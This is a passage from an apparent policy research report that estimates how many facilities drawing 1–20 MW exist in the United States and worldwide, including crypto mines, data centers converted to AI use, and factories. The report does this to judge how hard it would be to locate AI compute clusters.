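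Georgia Public Broadcasting (2025) counts "more than a dozen" mines in Georgia, including one with 250 MW of capacity in Sandersville. A local news count like this can add a few mines to EIA's list, but it is likely to miss mines that consist of a few containers behind a warehouse.

### Registers and hidden mines abroad

Russia has the most developed official register. Its tax service began registering miners in November 2024. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, private individuals don't have to register if they use less than 6,000 kWh a month. That is an average of about 8 kW, so the law requires every mine that draws one to twenty megawatts to register. Companies that house other people's machines must also register and name their customers.

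www1.ru's *Number of Official Miners in Russia Revealed* (2025) gives 518 miners and 91 of these hosting companies in March 2025. By February 2026 the tax service knew of 1,500 businesses and 4,000 private citizens, according to MEXC's *Over 5,500 crypto miners come out of the shadow economy* (2026). All of these figures count taxpayers. Fifty registered miners might keep their machines in one hosting company's building, and one company might own ten buildings.

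If the 1,500 businesses did all of Russia's mining, they would average about 2.3 MW each. Their real average must be lower, because MEXC reports that many miners still avoid registration. Hosting companies run the buildings, so the number of hosting companies may be a better guide to how many sites draw one to twenty megawatts, but the count of 91 is probably too low by now.

Russian officials should soon be able to count the mines in the band directly, if the entries in a new database are accurate. The Defiant's *Russia Sets Up National Registry to Track Crypto-Mining Equipment* describes this separate database, which links the type and capacity of mining machines to electricity-use data. Miners also had to update their entries in the tax register by June 5, 2026, and Acsour's *New requirements for miners from May 30* (2026) advises them to check whether their IP addresses are permanent.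 If the register holds these addresses, officials could compare them with the addresses that connect to mining pools, which might reveal unregistered mines.

The recent figures for Paraguay and Kazakhstan are hashrates, not lists of sites. At the loads estimated above, Paraguay could have at most about 900 mines averaging 1 MW, and Kazakhstan about 300. If mines averaging 8 MW drew 30% of the load, there would be only about 35 of them in Paraguay and 12 in Kazakhstan. Philpot describes Paraguay's miners as professional companies using cheap hydropower, which suggests large sites. Kazakhstan's government has rationed electricity and pursued illegal miners, who would be missing from any list of licensed miners.

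China is the largest gap in the count. Mining there is illegal, so no official list exists, but Philpot's figures imply about 2.4 GW of it. According to Cambridge's description of its method, underground miners often rely on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. China could therefore have several hundred mines that draw 1 to 20 MW, or very few if most of the hidden mines draw less than 1 MW or generate their own power.

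A ban doesn't always mean that mines are small. Venezuela reaffirmed its ban in May 2026, but its hashrate rose. Philpot quotes a researcher who attributes most Venezuelan mining to the state. The state mines with electricity that the national grid can't use, and nothing prevents these mines from being large.

Worldwide, 10% to 30% of 20 GW in mines averaging 8 MW would be about 250 to 750 mines. This range is less reliable than the American one because its assumptions come from American mines and nobody has tested them in Russia or China.

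### Mines that become AI data centers

Some of the mines on old lists now run AI. In Cambridge's mid-2024 survey, only 0.46% of the respondents' capacity, about 34 MW, went to high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. Philpot reports that two years later, publicly traded mining companies had announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and some expected to earn most of their 2026 revenue from it. These companies are reusing their land and grid connections and replacing the machines.

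An inspector who used EIA's January 2024 list to rule out known mines could miss sites that have since become AI data centers. Conversions may also cause double counting, since the same site could be on an old list of mines and a new list of data centers, possibly under different names. Regulators have been slow to adapt to conversions, and Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate them.

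Meter readings might show that a mine has been converted to AI computing even if its average load stays the same. EIA notes that miners in places with fluctuating electricity prices cut their use when prices rise. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can power down instantly and that the AI computing replacing them can't yet do so. Luxor sells services to miners and has an interest in presenting them as good for the grid, but the difference makes economic sense because a miner loses only a few hours of modest income by stopping. A site that used to switch off when electricity was expensive and now keeps running would deserve a closer look.

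Most conversions so far are probably at sites above 20 MW, because big companies are the ones announcing them. Small mines could still matter. A 5 MW mine has enough power for about 5,000 H100s, at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 1 MW per 1,000 chips. A 100 MW mine that gave 10 MW to AI chips would hold a cluster of 10,000, but the site would be far too large to appear in any count of 1–20 MW facilities.

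## Combining the sources into counts for the United States and the world

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers with more than 10 MW of capacity and 10,000 to 30,000 with more than 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this work, as do Scher and Thiergart. Data centers are a small part of the total number of facilities that draw 1 to 20 MW, but they are the part that AI governance researchers have tried hardest to count.

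### How Pilz and Heim got their numbers

Their work is a broad overview of the data-center industry, and the count was only one of many questions it covered. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals, and the capacities include power for cooling.

| Capacity | Best guess | 70% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 140 | 110–225 | company lists, plus guesses for China and smaller companies |
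| 10–100 MW | about 400 | 225–1,100 | judgment, starting from the row above |
| Above 0.1 MW | none given | 10,000–30,000 | directories of colocation sites |

For the top row, Pilz and Heim found 84 sites that seemed to be the largest belonging to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They assumed that 80% of these exceeded 100 MW, which gives 67. They then assumed that China had half as many, which brought the total to about 100, and added other companies' sites to reach 140. As a check, they used the roughly 45 GW drawn by the world's data centers. If the biggest sites drew at most half of that and averaged 100 MW each, there could be no more than 225.

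The estimate of 400 in the second row has much less support than the first row's. The paper gives no calculation for it, though an industry expert said it was probably the right order of magnitude. The published range of 335 to 1,325 comes from adding the first two rows' low ends together and their high ends together, so it is wider than a 70% interval unless both estimates err in the same direction.

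For small sites, Pilz and Heim used two lists of colocation facilities, one with about 2,200 entries and one with more than 8,500. They assumed that colocation facilities made up 40% of all data centers, which gives totals of 5,500 and 21,250. But the 40% seems to come from an estimate that colocation sites host 30% to 50% of the world's *hardware*. Pilz and Heim write that most enterprise data centers are about a tenth the size of a colocation site, so colocation's share of sites must be well below its share of hardware.

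If colocation sites host 40% of the hardware, small enterprise sites 12%, and the big cloud companies the rest, there would be three small enterprise sites for every colocation site. Colocation would then make up about 25% of all sites, and the longer list would imply 34,000 data centers, above the top of the interval.

EUDCA's count of European data centers provides a rough check on the 10,000–30,000 range. It includes almost 9,000 enterprise sites with at least 50 kW. If Europe has a quarter of the world's data centers, as Pilz and Heim suppose, there would be about 36,000 such sites worldwide. Many of those have less than 100 kW and wouldn't qualify, but the upper half of the range still looks more likely than the lower half.

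Pilz and Heim acknowledge that public data mostly cover colocation companies in the United States and Europe. They expect that many small enterprise sites and Chinese data centers are missing.

### Filling in the count at 1 MW

Pilz and Heim give no count for data centers above 1 MW, but it must lie between the counts above 10 MW and above 0.1 MW. The intervals for those two counts, taken at face value, give a range of 335 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same reasoning but put the range at 1,325 to 30,000. Their lower number is wrong because 1,325 is the top of the interval for sites above 10 MW. If the true count above 10 MW were 335, the bottom of that interval, the count above 1 MW could also be as low as 335.

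A range that wide is of little use, and narrowing it requires an assumption about how the number of sites falls with size. The simplest is a power law:

number above *x* MW = (number above 1 MW) × *x*^−*a*

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the size threshold divides the number of sites above it by the same factor. One megawatt is ten times 0.1 MW and a tenth of 10 MW, so the count above 1 MW is the square root of the product of the counts above 0.1 MW and 10 MW. With 20,000 sites above 0.1 MW and 540 above 10 MW (the sum of the 140 and 400 in the table), that is √(20,000 × 540), or about 3,290.

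| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Above 10 MW | 335 | 540 | 1,325 |
| Exponent *a* | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Above 1 MW | 1,830 | 3,290 | 6,300 |
| Above 20 MW | 200 | 310 | 830 |
| Capacity of 1–20 MW | 1,600 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Average load of 1–20 MW, at 58% use | 1,100 | 1,900 | 3,800 |

In 2023, the world had about 3,000 data centers with a capacity of 1 to 20 MW, or about 1,900 if they are counted by average load instead. This is an original calculation based on Pilz and Heim's figures, and Pilz and Heim are not responsible for the 1 MW count.

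### Testing the power law

The power law implies 6.1 data centers above 1 MW for every one above 10 MW. Newer data on individual sites give quite different ratios.

*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,132 American sites with capacities from 0.04 to 325 MW, a median of 4.5 MW and a mean of 13.75 MW. The researchers had capacity figures for 1,795 sites and predicted the rest, mostly from floor area. In a lognormal distribution with that median and mean, the natural logarithm of capacity has a standard deviation of 1.5, and 84% of sites are above 1 MW and 30% above 10 MW.

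*AI for AI* (2026) finds that a lognormal curve fits the capacities of data-center campuses in Texas well once one enormous project is excluded. The fitted mean is 225 MW, but the data include planned campuses, which are often far larger than existing ones.

| Data | Sites above 1 MW for each site above 10 MW |
|---|---|
| Power law through Pilz and Heim's figures | 6.1 |
| EU register, by computing power | 8.3 |
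| 2,132 US data centers | 2.8 |
| Texas campuses, built and planned | 1.3 |

The power law gives a ratio between the European and American ones, but its shape is wrong. In the European register, the count falls slowly with size between 0.5 and 1 MW (*a* is about 0.4) and much faster between 2 and 10 MW (*a* is about 1.0). A lognormal curve bends in the same way. Some of the bend may come from missing small sites, since the European register and the American directories both cover those poorly.

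The counts of large sites are harder to reconcile. The curve fitted to the 2,132 American data centers puts about 630 of them above 10 MW, more than Pilz and Heim's best guess for the whole world. Some of that gap comes from what each source counts as a site. Pilz and Heim counted Google's 24 locations, for example, while the American dataset often lists individual buildings.

The unit can't explain all of it, though. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) reports that the number of hyperscale sites doubled in the five years to the end of 2024. If growth was steady, there were about 990 a year earlier. Pilz and Heim use "hyperscale" for sites above 10 MW. The top of their interval for large sites therefore looks more accurate than the middle, and the high column of the interpolation, with 3,800 sites in the band, looks more accurate than the central one.

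Growth since 2023 has probably added a few hundred sites to the band worldwide, which is well within the uncertainty about how many there were in 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 hyperscale sites at the end of 2025, about 370 more than the estimate for 2023, but many of the new sites are too big for the band. Enterprise capacity barely grew for years until AI increased it slightly.

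### China's missing data centers

China is the largest gap in the world count. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports 449 data centers there at the end of 2023. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, from the newsletter sinocities, gives around 400, or perhaps 700 counting smaller centers.

These counts are hard to reconcile with China's electricity use. Carbon Brief cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China accounted for 25% of the world's data-center electricity in 2024, and gives a range of 100 to 200 TWh for 2025. If 449 sites used that much electricity, their average load would be 25 to 51 MW, compared with about 7 MW for the roughly 3,000 American data centers in Pew's count.

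The big operators' sites don't support the explanation that Chinese data centers are simply huge. Baxtel's *China Data Center Market* lists 57 operating sites for China Telecom, Huawei Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Centrin Data, with an average capacity of 30 MW. At 58% use, they would draw about 17 MW on average. Even these sites, which belong to the country's best-known operators, would draw less than the 449 would need to, so a lot of the electricity must be going to sites that nobody has listed.

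The number of Chinese data centers that draw one to twenty megawatts is mostly guesswork. If China had as many data centers in this range per terawatt-hour as the United States, it would have about 700 to 1,400. The count would be lower if China's sites were larger, and higher if it had many small company and government data centers, which Chinese rules that keep data inside the country give operators a reason to build. A range of 300 to 2,000, with a central guess of 900, seems fair.

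Data Center Dynamics reports ministry figures showing that many data centers in China's secondary cities run at half their capacity. A list of capacities would therefore overstate the number of facilities at the bottom of the band.

City records could replace some of the guesswork in the Chinese estimate. For its 2026 energy inspections, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization requires energy reports from computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks, and attaches a list of the organizations covered. Chinese statistics usually rate a standard rack at 2.5 kW, so the threshold is 2 MW of computing power. At the rates found in the European register, a site at the threshold would average 1.1 to 1.4 MW, just above the bottom of the band. Similar lists from a dozen large cities would improve the estimate more than another commercial directory.

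Adding the 900 to about 1,000 data centers in the EU and 1,300 in the United States gives 3,200. Pilz and Heim suggest that the United States, Europe and China have somewhat more than three-quarters of the world's data centers. That makes roughly 4,000 in the band worldwide, with a plausible range of 2,500 to 7,000. The estimate of 4,000 is about twice the central interpolation and close to the high one.

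### The US total by class

The American total needs three rows that the separate surveys don't supply directly.

The first estimate is for hyperscale sites. In the later study by Guidi and colleagues, the median hyperscale capacity was 36 MW, which gives an average load of 21 MW at 58% use. A little under half of their 403 sites should therefore fall in the 1–20 MW band.

The second is for campuses where the whole site reaches 1 MW but no single building does. There could be a few thousand such campuses.

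The third count covers industry outside manufacturing, such as oil fields, mineral mines and large farms, along with waterworks. Utilities sold industrial customers 213 TWh more than factories bought. If sites in the one-to-twenty-megawatt band used 41% of that difference and averaged 30 GWh a year each, as factories seem to, there would be about 2,900 of them. The central value is lower, at 2,500, because the difference includes many small farms.

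| Class of US site | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation data centers | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Hyperscale data centers averaging under 20 MW | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| Enterprise data centers and server rooms | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 75 | 150 | 300 |
| Factories | 10,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Commercial buildings above 1 MW | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Campuses of smaller buildings | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
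| Other industry and waterworks | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Overlaps | −3,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| **Total** | **17,400** | **26,000** | **37,400** |

The enterprise row is the weakest of the data-center rows. Its central value comes from the estimate that 160 to 240 server rooms reach 1 MW. The high value assumes that enterprise sites make up nearly 30% of American data centers in the band, roughly their share of the reports in the European register.

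The three data-center rows add up to 1,300. The earlier dataset of 2,132 sites gives a similar count, since its lognormal curve puts 65% of them, or about 1,400, in the band at 58% use. That dataset is incomplete. Guidi and colleagues cite a national total of 2,990, and if the missing sites were like the listed ones, about 1,950 would be in the band. The missing sites are probably smaller than the listed ones, so 1,300 to 1,400 seems about right.

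### Removing the overlaps

Nobody has matched these lists site by site, so the deduction for overlaps is a judgment. Its largest part, about 1,000 in the central case, is for hospitals and universities with two or more buildings above 1 MW behind one grid connection.

Standalone data centers account for perhaps another 300, because EIA's survey counts them among commercial buildings. About 100 of the enterprise server rooms are probably inside hospitals or offices that the table already includes. Factories that share a connection with a neighbor account for another 250 or so.

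The rest is for data centers and cryptocurrency mines that utilities classify as industrial. Their electricity is part of the 213 TWh gap, so some of them are in the table twice. The low column deducts more for all of this and the high column less.

### Where the error comes from

Factories make up nearly half of the total, and almost nine-tenths when combined with commercial premises. The data centers discussed in governance papers make up only 5%.

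Adding up all the low values, or all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their squares add up instead, and the range narrows to about 22,000 to 31,000. Factories account for 37% of the combined squared error on the high side, other industry for 26%, commercial buildings and campuses for about 16% each, overlaps for 4%, and data centers and cryptocurrency mines together for about 1%. Doubling the number of colocation sites would raise the total count by only 3% or 4%.

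The errors in these estimates are probably not independent, though. The estimates for factories and commercial buildings each depend on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured directly, and the estimate for other industry uses figures from factories. If large loads are more common than those curves suggest, all three estimates are too low, so a range of 20,000 to 35,000 is safer.

The utility figures are consistent with the central total of 26,000 but don't narrow the estimate. Scaling up from meter counts in Texas gave 21,000 to 51,000 accounts, and scaling up from one Illinois suburb gave 13,000 to 51,000. The central total is in the lower half of both ranges. If the true number is higher, the missing sites are most likely in industries that neither EIA survey covers.

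The implied electricity use is also plausible. At the average loads estimated for each class, the 26,000 sites would use roughly 650 TWh a year, an average of just under 3 MW per site. The total is a little over a quarter of what utilities sold to commercial, industrial and transportation customers in 2022.

Data centers make up about one in seven sites between 10 and 20 MW, compared with one in twenty for the band as a whole. This upper range includes perhaps 850 factories, 200 data centers, 170 other industrial sites and 100 or so commercial buildings and campuses.

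### Scaling to the world

Other countries rarely publish surveys like EIA's, so the world count of factories has to be estimated from total electricity use. International Energy Agency figures cited in the earlier study by Guidi and colleagues imply that the world uses about 25,000 TWh a year. If industry uses roughly two-fifths of that, it uses about 10,000 TWh, or about ten times as much as American industry. Multiplying the 14,500 American factories and other industrial sites by ten gives about 145,000 worldwide.

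This is very rough, mainly because plant size differs so much between industries. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminum, much of it at sites that draw far more than 20 MW. A country with many smelters can use a lot of electricity but have few sites in the 1 to 20 MW band, and a country full of small workshops could also have few because most of its sites would draw less than 1 MW.

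The effect is easy to see by changing the two numbers behind the American estimate:

sites in the band = industrial electricity × share used in the band ÷ average use of such a site

Applying the American share of 41% and average of 30 GWh per site to 10,000 TWh gives about 137,000 sites. A share of 25% and an average of 40 GWh would give 62,500, while 50% and 20 GWh would give 250,000. Both alternatives are plausible, and nothing published shows which is closer for China or India.

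Commercial premises are no easier to count. If services use a fifth of the world's electricity, they use about 3.6 times as much as American commercial customers. Scaling up the American count by that ratio suggests around 40,000 sites worldwide. But much of the world has smaller shops and less air conditioning than the United States, and hospitals vary widely between countries.

| Class of site worldwide | Low | Central | High |
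|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 2,500 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 250 | 450 | 750 |
| Factories and other industry | 60,000 | 140,000 | 250,000 |
| Hospitals, campuses and other commercial sites | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **83,000** | **184,000** | **338,000** |

The world total is probably in the low hundreds of thousands, but it is too uncertain to quote more precisely. The data-center row is the best supported, at least outside China, and makes up about 2% of the total.

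### Counting only flat loads

Most of these sites wouldn't look much like an AI cluster in hourly meter readings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others.

The table below estimates how many American sites have a load factor of at least about 0.8. It holds the central count of each class fixed and varies only the share of sites with a flat load. These shares are judgments, because no utility seems to have published the distribution of load factors.

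| Class of US site | All sites | Flat load, low | Flat load, central | Flat load, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1,300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 150 | 50 | 120 | 150 |
| Factories | 12,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Other industry and waterworks | 2,500 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Commercial buildings and campuses | 12,000 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| **Total, after overlaps in the first column** | **26,000** | **2,600** | **6,400** | **11,500** |

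The central value for factories includes most chemical plants, the paper mills and refineries in the band, chip factories, and some food and plastics plants. The low value includes only about half of the chemical plants, since many make their products in batches. The high value also includes nearly all the food and plastics plants in the band.

The count of commercial sites falls the most because their electricity use varies. Hospitals never close, but their air conditioning uses the most electricity on summer afternoons, and much of a university empties at night. The remaining commercial sites are mostly cold stores, telephone exchanges and a few unusual buildings.

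On these figures, the total falls from 26,000 sites to 6,400, and data centers' share rises from 5% to about 16%. Factories are still the largest class, but a chemical plant or paper mill is fairly easy to recognize from its permits or from the air.

A load-factor cutoff of 0.8 would miss Vercellino and colleagues' simulated site, which had a load factor of 0.65 with 60% of its machines busy. A cutoff of 0.6 would include it, but would also bring back many of the hospitals and factories that the stricter cutoff had removed.
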